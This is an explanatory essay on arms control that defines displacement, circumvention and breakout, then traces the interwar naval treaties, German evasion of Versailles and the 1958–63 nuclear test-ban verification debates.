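# Circumvention and Verification in Arms Control, from Naval Treaties to Limits on AI Training Compute

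## The basic ideas of limits, displacement and verification

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the five leading naval powers. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the signatories built those instead.

Arms control, roughly as the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament* defines it, is any cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, or less violent if it comes. It is broader than disarmament, which aims to get rid of weapons altogether. Modern attempts at arms control began with the Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907. Since then, the rules have become stricter and spread to more kinds of weapon and activity, according to the lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003).

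Many agreements limit the number of weapons. New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association, in *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, pointed out that the two countries could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years. Other agreements restrict weapons with a particular property. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, classes New START as a quantitative limit and the INF Treaty as a qualitative one. Under either kind of limit, a state that wants to go on competing can still do so in whatever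 the treaty omits. The INF Treaty, for example, banned truck-launched missiles with a range of 1,000 kilometres but not ship-launched ones.

### The terms

An invented treaty helps to keep the terms apart. Two navies agree to hold no more than ten battleships each, and the text defines a battleship as any warship above 10,000 tonnes. The ceiling of ten is a *limit*, meaning a ceiling or ban that an agreement places on a defined object or activity. A navy that secretly launches an eleventh battleship commits a *violation*, a breach of what the agreement actually says. If it stops at ten and puts the money into submarines, the result is *displacement*: effort moves from a limited activity into one the agreement does not cover. (Naval architects use the same word for a ship's weight, which is a different matter.)

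Suppose instead that the navy designs a ship of 9,900 tonnes and gives it a battleship's guns. This is *circumvention*, which means defeating the purpose of an agreement while keeping to its wording. Or suppose the navy stores guns, turrets and armour plate for six more battleships, then renounces the treaty and finishes all six before the other navy can respond. This is *breakout*, which means leaving an agreement or openly breaking its limits fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond.

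The difference between a violation and circumvention is a legal one, and lawyers can usually tell the two apart. In *Evading international law*, Buzas (2017) calls circumvention "evasion" and describes it as a false positive, because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation. In his account, the state deliberately uses arguably legal means to escape an inconvenient obligation.

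Displacement does not imply wrongdoing. A navy may buy submarines because they are useful, and whether the purchase also circumvents the battleship treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. The submarines defeat that purpose if the two governments wanted to save money, but may not if they wanted to stop a race in one especially threatening kind of ship.

### Verification

*Verification* means gathering evidence about compliance and judging whether that compliance is good enough. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates monitoring, which produces the evidence, from the judgement that follows.

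States watch one another with *national technical means*, their own remote monitoring such as satellites, seismometers and radio interception. They also exchange declarations of what they hold and where they keep it, and some treaties add *on-site inspection*, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility under agreed rules. All of these methods leave gaps. A satellite photograph of a missile silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries, so negotiators adopt a *counting rule*, a convention that assigns a number to a weapon based on what outsiders can observe, such as a fixed number of warheads per missile type. Inspectors who visit every facility on a declared list may learn nothing about an *undeclared site*, a facility that a party should have reported but did not. Inspectors can easily find *dual-use* equipment, which has both civilian and military applications,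 but they then have to work out what its owner is doing with it.

UNIDIR judges verification by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. It does not require verification to detect every violation, since no system does.

A breach must be detected and answered before the violator can profit from it. Suppose the navy with parts in store for six battleships can complete them in 12 months, while its rival needs 36 months to build six of its own. Even if the rival detects the work on the first day, it will finish two years behind. Verification would have to detect the stored parts, such as turrets, before assembly begins. This is why UNIDIR emphasizes detecting preparations for a violation, before the violation itself.

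A small breach matters more when the limit is low. Fifty hidden warheads add half a per cent to an arsenal of 10,000 but ten per cent to one of 500. *Entangled America*, an opinion essay in The National Interest, reflects the same arithmetic when it says that breakout became a more real issue once the START treaties of the early 1990s had cut the number of strategic warheads.

Limits also differ in how easy they are to check. Inspectors can prove a violation of a complete ban by finding a single prohibited missile, but to prove a violation of a ceiling of ten battleships, they have to count more than ten. UNIDIR says that this difference encouraged the INF negotiators to choose a complete ban.

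Weapons that are hard to count can also be left out of a treaty altogether. The National Interest essay gives this difficulty, along with that of locating the weapons, as the reason short-range and battlefield nuclear weapons have not been limited. It adds that Caspar Weinberger, US defense secretary in the 1980s, put the whole Soviet nuclear stockpile at about 35,000 weapons, when the true figure was closer to 45,000. The essay is polemical and its figures are round, but if negotiators leave out what they cannot count, the categories open to displacement will tend to be the hardest to monitor.

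### Seeing compliance and restraining a rival

A treaty is verifiable if the parties can see whether the others are complying, and it works if compliance holds the rival back. A treaty can meet either condition without the other, though people often assume that knowing whether it is verifiable tells them whether it works.

In the invented treaty, monthly harbour visits could confirm ten battleships with complete confidence while the submarine fleet tripled, so the treaty would restrain very little even though every party complied. Detecting a violation does not ensure restraint either. Syria's government used chemical weapons hundreds of times during the country's civil war despite having joined the treaty that bans them. Other states responded with sanctions and some military strikes, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *What Is Arms Control?*, but Bashar al-Assad stayed in power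 until rebels overthrew him in 2024. UNIDIR acknowledges that verification cannot replace enforcement and can do little to deter a party that does not mind getting caught. According to a study of disarmament verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), verification can do little even to preserve a treaty unless many other conditions are in place.

States sometimes limit their arms without verification, and there is little need for it when a state no longer wants the weapons it is giving up. At the end of the Cold War, the United States withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons from Europe without demanding the same of Moscow. *How to control?* attributes the reductions in large part to military leaders, who had come to see these weapons as an obstacle to American dominance with conventional forces.

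The two questions are still connected. Even after an agreement, each party has a reason to cheat while the other complies, and the risk of exposure weakens that reason. UNIDIR argues that fairly modest verification can deter cheating, since a state that cheats can't know how long it will go undetected, and that several independent sources of information deter better than one. Verification also lets an honest state prove its compliance, which makes it easier for the other side to stay within the limit. But verification deters only violations, so it does not stop a navy that keeps to its limit of ten battleships from lawfully building thirty submarines.

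### A small model of displacement

How much does a rival recover by moving its effort? The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real arsenal.

Suppose a state spends 100 on two kinds of arms, x and y. Each costs 1 per unit, and the two count equally towards military capability. Without a treaty, the state buys 50 of each and has a capability of 50. If a treaty caps x at 25 and the budget stays at 100, the state buys 75 of y.

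Its new capability depends on how well y can substitute for x. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which runs from zero (extra of one good is useless without more of the other) to infinity (either good can fully replace the other). With equal weights, capability is C = [½x^ρ + ½y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. In the cases below, the formula reduces to simple averages.

| How well y replaces x | Capability | x cut to 25, y left at 50 | x cut to 25, y raised to 75 | Total spending needed to regain 50 |
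|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | (x + y)/2 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 |
| σ = 1 | √(xy), the geometric mean | 35.4 | 43.3 | 125 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2xy/(x + y), the harmonic mean | 33.3 | 37.5 | No finite sum is enough |
| Not at all | The smaller of x and y | 25 | 25 | No finite sum is enough |

The column with y left at 50 shows what the cap would do if the state did not spend the savings. With σ = 1, the cap alone lowers capability by 14.6 points, and moving the money into y restores 7.9 of them, a little over half. With σ = 0.5, displacement restores only a quarter of the loss.

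A state can sometimes restore its old capability by spending more. With σ = 1, it needs 100 of y alongside its 25 of x, for a total of 125, a quarter more than it used to spend. With σ = 0.5, capability approaches 50 as y grows but never reaches it, and spending a total of 500 yields 47.5.

Displacement is probably partial in most real cases. A state that deliberately buys a mixture of arms usually does so because each kind does something the other does badly, so a treaty that upsets the mixture leaves the state with less capability or higher costs. The exception is perfect substitution, where the cap achieves nothing. Negotiators who limit the wrong kind of object can come close to that result.

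The model can overstate the effect of a limit because it holds σ fixed. Once money flows into y, engineers will look for ways to make y substitute for x, and a limit that weakens the rival considerably in its first year may have little effect in its tenth. The model can also understate the effect, because it assumes that y stays cheap however much the state orders, when shipyards and trained crews may be scarce. It also leaves out the other state. If two equal states accept the same cap and shift their budgets the same way, both drop from 50 to 43.3 with σ = 1, and the balance between them does not change.

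Displacement can even be desirable, as in the standard example that Maurer (2018) sets out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Large land-based missiles are good targets for other large land-based missiles, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire its own before they are destroyed. Missile submarines are very hard to find and destroy, so a government that relies on them can wait. A treaty that pushed warheads out of silos and into submarines might leave both arsenals as large as before and still make war less likely. Critics reply that weapons do not divide so clearly into safe and dangerous kinds, and that governments often cannot tell which kind a rival is buying.

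### What a limit is for

A verdict on displacement therefore depends on what the parties wanted from the limit: less danger, lower cost, warning or advantage.

Most people have in mind reducing danger as the purpose of arms limits. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* names both making war less likely and making it less destructive if it breaks out. Tulliu and Schmalberger explain how an arms race can make war more likely. The same weapon can serve attack or defence, so each side tends to read the other's purchases as a sign of aggressive intent, and growing tension increases the temptation to strike first. Judging whether a limit reduces danger requires finding out where the displaced effort went and whether it is more or less alarming there.

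The treaty in the model saves no money, because the state spends 100 both before and after it. A state determined to keep a capability of 50 pays more than it would have without a treaty. Governments save money only if they cut the budget along with the weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations says they can do so when they have assurance that their rivals are doing the same, so savings also depend on verification.

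Displacement undermines a treaty's other purposes more than it undermines warning. When a treaty requires states to declare their forces and admit inspectors, each government knows roughly what the other has and learns early about changes, which helps leaders avoid miscalculations. Even if a limit of ten battleships doesn't reduce a rival's total strength, it may give two years' notice of an eleventh, though no notice of other weapons.

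A state can also want a limit for the advantage it brings. Maurer describes governments that use agreements to shift a competition into areas that suit them, for instance from land to sea, or from numbers to quality. These governments intend the displacement. Rivals can also sign the same text for different gains. The Washington treaty gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and it gave Japan an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan much the stronger power in its own region. The cruisers built afterwards cost all the signatories money but did not undo either of those gains.

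## Naval treaties and German disarmament, 1919 to 1936

After the First World War, the victors imposed arms limits on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 and sent inspectors to enforce them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the five strongest naval powers accepted limits on their own fleets, without inspectors. Both systems had broken down by the end of 1936.

### What the Washington treaty limited

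The Washington treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster but more thinly armoured. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all had new capital ships under construction or on order, and the cost worried all three governments. Japan's naval spending had risen from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, according to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of the negotiations. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships each navy could have (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, HM Stationery Office, 1924).

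| Total tonnage allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| All other warships | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches in calibre. The parties also agreed to lay down no capital ships, with a few exceptions, for ten years from November 1921, and to get rid of many they already had. The scrapping tables list 45 completed American, British and Japanese ships, along with 13 unfinished American and six unfinished Japanese ships. Most of the completed ships were old and losing them mattered little, but the unfinished ones would have been among the most powerful afloat.

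A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons, using hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into carriers, and Japan eventually converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

Every other warship had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry no gun above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many of these ships as it liked. The delegates had tried to apply the capital-ship ratio to smaller ships too, but France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, settled for a limit on the size of each ship.

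### The cruiser race

A cruiser is a medium-sized warship that scouts for the battle fleet, protects merchant ships and attacks the enemy's. Cruisers of the First World War normally weighed between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually had 6-inch guns. The treaty's limits were close to the weight and gun size of an exceptional class, the British *Hawkins*, which weighed 9,750 tons and had 7.5-inch guns for fighting German raiders on distant oceans. Almost every cruiser in service was therefore below the limits, and navies began building up to them.

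American admirals had wanted such a ship before the conference met, and in 1920 one of them proposed ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons. As Fanning explains, the US Navy had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots. It also preferred the 8-inch gun, which fired a 250-pound shell, to the 6-inch gun, which fired a 100-pound shell. Designers could fit all this into 10,000 tons only by reducing the armour. Large cruisers would probably have appeared without the treaty, but the treaty gave every navy the same target when none of them could spend much on battleships.

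The new ships cost about $10 million each. In 1927 Time credited Britain with 14, Japan with four, France with three, Italy with two, and the United States with two under construction. Most of the British ships were also unfinished.

Britain led this race but had good reason to want it stopped. It needed many cruisers to police its empire, and Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, puts the number at 70. At 10,000 tons each, 70 cruisers would have totaled 700,000 tons, a third more than Britain's tonnage allowance for capital ships. The Admiralty wanted smaller cruisers so it could afford enough of them.

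The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 (U.S. State Department, *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). France and Italy stayed away. Britain proposed smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns, but according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019), it wanted so many that they would have required at least twice the tonnage limit the Americans were offering. The Americans wanted fewer, larger ships. Japan cared more about the ratio between the fleets, because its planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in home waters and the Washington treaty had given them 60. The conference failed. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach an agreement and should only advise at the next conference.

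### The London treaty of 1930 and the ships that escaped it

Three years later, in the London treaty, the same three powers did limit their totals of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but did not accept these limits, which appear in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
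|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches), number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less), tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan's total across the four tonnage rows is 69.8 per cent of the American total, almost exactly the share it had asked for at Geneva. The treaty also extended the three powers' pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and removed nine more capital ships from their battle fleets.

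The cap on heavy cruisers reduced building plans. A. V. Alexander, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the United States had come to London planning 23 of them and would now complete no more than 15 before 1936. Britain would drop three planned cruisers, and Japan would stop at the 12 it had. A newspaper report of his statement is in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

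The navies then turned to light cruisers. The treaty defined a light cruiser by its guns, and a ship with 6-inch guns could still weigh 10,000 tons. Japan laid down four ships of the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, about twice as many as a typical light cruiser had. The United States answered with nine ships of the *Brooklyn* type, each with fifteen 6-inch guns, and Britain with the *Southampton* class, which had twelve. Japan had prepared for breakout by designing the *Mogami* class to take larger guns later. In 1939 and 1940, when the treaty no longer applied, it replaced the fifteen guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns, which gave it four heavy cruisers without building new hulls.

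Other designs exploited the exemptions for small ships. The treaty did not count surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats just below that weight and gave them nearly the armament of a destroyer. This made them top-heavy. One of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934 with the loss of about 100 men, and the navy had to rebuild the others. Another clause exempted ships of up to 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, at most four guns above 3 inches and a top speed of 20 knots or less. The American gunboats *Erie* and *Charleston* matched these limits exactly, at 2,000 tons and 20 knots with four 6-inch guns.

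The Washington limits did not cover small carriers because the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan laid down *Ryujo* in 1929 with a planned weight of about 8,000 tons so that it would not count. The London treaty closed this gap the following year by counting carriers of any size. Japan then built submarine tenders that it could convert quickly, and two of them became the carriers *Zuiho* and *Shoho* in 1940 and 1942.

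Each time treaty limits pushed navies to build a different type of ship, they gained less from it. A heavy cruiser was useful but was no substitute for a battleship, because its shells weighed 250 pounds and those of a 16-inch battleship gun weighed about 2,100. The large light cruisers were also worth building, but the 600-ton torpedo boats that came later were dangerous to their own crews. In the model of two kinds of arms, each new ship was a poorer substitute for the one it replaced.

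### Checking compliance without inspectors

The parties relied on declarations. Under the Washington treaty, a navy that replaced a capital ship or carrier had to tell the others when it authorized the new ship, laid the keel and finished construction, and to give the ship's weight and dimensions. The London treaty extended similar reporting to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with reports due within a month of laying the keel and within a month of completion. Governments compared these declarations with newspaper reports and what their spies and naval attachés (officers posted to embassies) could learn.

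Observation from outside was enough to verify the main limits. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals had time to notice and respond. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) quote the British Admiralty's 1932 judgement that the number of ships and the size of their guns did not need inspection, because there could be no real doubt about either. They argue that naval limits succeeded while efforts to limit armies and air forces failed partly because navies could be checked without inspectors, and governments feared what inspectors would learn.

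Weight was harder to check. The treaties used standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, the negotiators left these out to avoid penalizing Britain and the United States, whose ships had to steam long distances. But an attaché who saw how deep a ship sat in the water had to guess how much of its weight was fuel. The Admiralty accepted that small excesses would go unnoticed but expected to detect large ones.

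Warships often exceeded the treaty limits by small amounts. Italy cheated, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* names only Germany and Japan as having done so. After an explosion damaged the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* in 1936, she went into dock at Gibraltar, where the British could see that she weighed well over the 10,000-ton limit. Several Japanese heavy cruisers were overweight by about a tenth or more. Japan declared the *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons, but the ships weighed well over 10,000 tons once the navy had strengthened their hulls.

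The United States also built heavier ships, but did so legally. The Washington treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to the ships they kept. The US Navy applied this clause to its two converted carriers, which displaced about 36,000 tons instead of 33,000.

None of this changed the balance between the battle fleets, and an extra thousand tons of armour on a cruiser was a modest gain. In the most famous case of secrecy, Japan's government denied rumours in May 1936 that it was designing a giant battleship. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, says that Japan had laid the keel of the 66,000-ton *Yamato* nearly 18 months earlier, which would have been a gross violation. The usual date is November 1937, ten months after the Washington treaty expired, so the ship was probably lawful. The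 denial was still false, since design work had begun in 1934. Hall also says that Japan declined to join a new system for exchanging information because it valued its rivals' building plans less than the freedom to keep its own secret.

### Germany under inspection

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany much more severely. The army could have at most 100,000 long-service volunteers and no tanks, heavy field artillery or poison gas. The treaty banned military aircraft and submarines, and it limited replacements for Germany's old battleships to 10,000 tons each. It also described these limits as a step towards general disarmament, and Fanning notes that German leaders reminded the other powers of that promise throughout the 1920s.

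The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, with several hundred Allied officers, began work in 1920. Its teams visited barracks, depots and factories, compared what they found with German declarations, and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of small arms. German liaison officers accompanied the teams and sometimes warned sites in advance. The Allies could enforce compliance through their occupation of the Rhineland. When an inspection in 1924 and 1925 found continuing breaches, the Allies postponed their withdrawal from the Cologne area by about a year.

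British and French officials thought that this supervision worked, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite. They were mostly right about large weapons on German soil. In the mid-1920s Germany had no air force and no tank units, and it could not have fought France. But it kept its military knowledge. The army trained soldiers to command above their rank so that they could later lead a larger force, and a German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines for foreign navies.

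The inspectors had no right to enter the Soviet Union, which cooperated with Germany for its own reasons. From 1925 the German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, which trained about 120 fighter pilots before it closed in 1933. A tank school near Kazan and a poison gas testing ground followed, and all of this violated the treaty. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the collaboration in December 1926. The Allies knew about some of the violations but had lost the will to pursue them, and that same month they agreed to withdraw the commission, which left Germany at the end of January 1927.

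Inspection removed Germany's weapons but left it able to rearm. Lipetsk trained only a hundred or so pilots, too few for an air force, but it also gave Germany instructors, as well as aircraft and tactics that had already been tested. These shortened the time Germany needed to build an air force after Hitler took power in 1933.

Germany used the wording of the Versailles treaty to build more powerful ships than the Allies had intended. The Allies had expected the 10,000-ton limit to produce slow ships for coastal defence. In 1929 Germany laid down *Deutschland*, the first of three "pocket battleships", with six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave it a very long range. It could outgun any cruiser built under the Washington rules and outrun all but a few battleships. The Washington treaty would have classed it as a capital ship because of its guns, but Germany was not a party. The design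 circumvented Versailles and also violated it slightly, since the ships exceeded 10,000 tons, *Deutschland* by about 600. The limit on Germany's ships led indirectly to new battleships elsewhere in Europe. France responded in 1932 with the battleship *Dunkerque*, within its Washington allowance, and Italy laid down two larger battleships in 1934.

The example most often given of a gap in the Treaty of Versailles is rockets, which nobody in 1919 regarded as serious weapons. The treaty restricted artillery in detail but did not mention them. Around 1930 the German army's ordnance office began studying rockets as a possible replacement for the long-range guns it could not have, and in 1932 it took on a young engineer, Wernher von Braun. His work led to the V-2 missile, which Germany first fired at Paris and London in September 1944. The gap helps explain why the army started early, but it explains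 less about the V-2 itself, because most of the money came after 1935, when Germany was openly ignoring the treaty and no longer needed a lawful alternative to artillery.

Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, and the former Allies protested but did nothing to stop him. In June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. Hall thinks the British were naive to sign and that the agreement did nothing to limit the German navy's growth. The one benefit he sees is that Britain, which knew the size of the fleet Germany was aiming for and did not fear it, spent money on its air force before 1940 instead of on extra battleships.

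### What the naval limits achieved

The pause in battleship building lasted much longer than the cruiser truce. Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a battleship between 1921 and 1937. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade while still buying other arms.

It is less certain how much of the saving came from the treaties. Hall points out that Britain and the United States stayed below their limits for smaller ships until the last years of the system, and that France and Italy did not use their full battleship allowance. Governments with tight budgets and no expectation of war may not have wanted more ships. But in 1921 the United States and Japan were building 19 capital ships between them, which they then agreed to abandon. Hughes suspected that Congress would not pay to finish the American ones. If he was right, the treaty's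 achievement was to get Japan and Britain to stop building too, in return for the United States giving up ships it might not have finished anyway.

The system ended because Japan wanted equality and the other powers would not grant it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended the agreement for all parties two years later. On 15 January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of a second conference in London. Few people were alarmed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed a naval race.

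Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. Battleships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, but the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers refused to join. Japan refused, and the limit went back up. Hall judges that this last treaty had no effect on what its signatories built. He attributes the collapse of the whole system to its being "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive".

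Historians still disagree about whether the treaties weakened the United States against Japan in 1941. The complaint dates to 1922, when Captain Dudley Knox, an American naval officer, wrote that the promise not to fortify the western Pacific bases had left his country unable to defend the Philippines. Japan captured the Philippines within five months of attacking Pearl Harbor.

The battle fleet figures do not support the claim that the treaties crippled the US Navy. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* reports that by the early 1930s the navy had two-thirds more battleships than Japan and about 80 per cent more heavy guns, and concludes that it had lost a little ground at most. It is also unclear whether the United States would have fortified its islands if it had been free to. Its promise not to do so lapsed at the end of 1936, but in 1939 the House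 of Representatives refused to pay for harbour works at Guam.

The limits may also have restrained Japan more than they did the United States, which had far more industry and was not using all of it. When the limits ended, Japan built quickly and the United States eventually built much more. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70 per cent, with most of the new ships due from 1943. Japanese planners could see that their position would soon get worse, which gave them a reason to attack in 1941. The historian Stephen Pelz traces the race that led to Pearl Harbor back to the failure of the London conference.

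Carriers make the 1922 treaty's effect harder to judge from battleship numbers alone. *Akagi* and *Kaga*, two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, began as capital ships that the treaty listed for scrapping. Without the treaty, Japan would probably have finished *Akagi* as a battlecruiser and *Kaga* as a battleship.

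## Test bans and missile launcher limits, 1958 to 1979

The navies of the 1920s could count one another's battleships without sending inspectors. Nuclear weapons were much harder to observe from outside, and the Soviet government, which expected foreign inspectors to spy, would admit few or none. American and Soviet negotiators therefore limited weapons and activities that each side could observe from beyond the other's borders. They banned nuclear tests in the open air in 1963 and capped missile launchers in 1972. Both countries then continued testing underground and put more warheads on each missile.

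### The experts' network of 1958

Fallout from hydrogen bombs had made a test ban a popular cause. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and arrange controls afterwards, while the American government wanted the controls first. In July 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts, to work out whether anyone could police a ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) follows the technical arguments from that conference to the treaty of 1963.

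The experts agreed quickly about explosions in the air, which produce sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere by sampling the fallout 5 to 20 days later. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) If an explosion is deep enough underground to contain its debris, distant observers can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Lay had already told the National Security Council, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, that the existing American system would almost certainly detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons but could not identify it as nuclear.

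The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground should first move down. To use this test, seismologists had to see the first movement clearly above the background noise at several stations, which meant building many stations. They also had to trust the operators because, as Western delegates pointed out, a technician could swap a few wires and make an upward movement look like a downward one on the record.

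The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

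In August both sides recommended a network based on Penney's plan. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957. They left open who would decide on inspections. The Western governments wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviet government wanted to judge each case and to have a veto.

### Earthquakes and the big hole

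In January 1959 the American delegation in Geneva presented new data from underground tests in Nevada. The first movement of the ground was harder to read than the experts had assumed, and many more earthquakes seemed to match an explosion of a given size. The Americans now thought Penney's network would reach its 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes in those two countries was about zero.

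Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, when the real number is about 7,500. He had also underestimated what a dense network could detect and how strongly explosions shake the ground. Seismologists relate an explosion's magnitude to its yield in kilotons with a formula fitted to past tests. The American threshold in the talks was magnitude 4.75, and the corresponding yield depended heavily on the formula.

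| Formula (logarithms to base 10) | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | Romney's apparent assumption, about 1960 | 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada test site, published in 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that figure on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests for the time being. Everyone on the American side thought of it as a 20-kiloton limit. The ban would have stopped any test above 2.5 kilotons at the site the Soviet Union later used most, making it about four times stricter there than in Nevada. There was some evidence of this difference that March, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground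 in Kirgizia and reported a signal equal to that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, said he did not believe them.

Latter also made the most damaging argument against a ban. A buried bomb normally crushes the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called *decoupling*, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. When he and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva in late 1959, the Soviet delegates accepted the physics but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice. They also asked why a government that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to get round it.

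Later work supported the theory but not its most alarming version. An American panel had already concluded in March 1959 that a cavity would probably make an explosion look about ten times smaller. In 1960 tests with chemical explosives, cavities weakened the signal by a factor of less than 300. The United States then planned a $3.2 million experiment with a 100-ton nuclear explosion in a specially built cavity, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig. It instead used a cavity that an earlier five-kiloton explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. A small bomb fired there in 1966 gave a signal about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid rock. A country hiding a test this way would first have had to create the cavity with a five-kiloton explosion that seismologists could record.

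### Three inspections or seven

Instruments could not settle every case, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites and look for a drill hole, fresh spoil or leaking radioactivity. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government offered three, then withdrew the offer and argued that each country's own instruments were enough. After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but he would accept only two or three a year (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

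Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections. The encyclopedia article *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that the United States eventually lowered this to seven, and the Soviet Union refused. Richards and Zavales connect the figures seven and three with a parallel dispute over how many sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", the Soviet Union would host. The two sides also had not agreed on how inspectors would work, and Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections.

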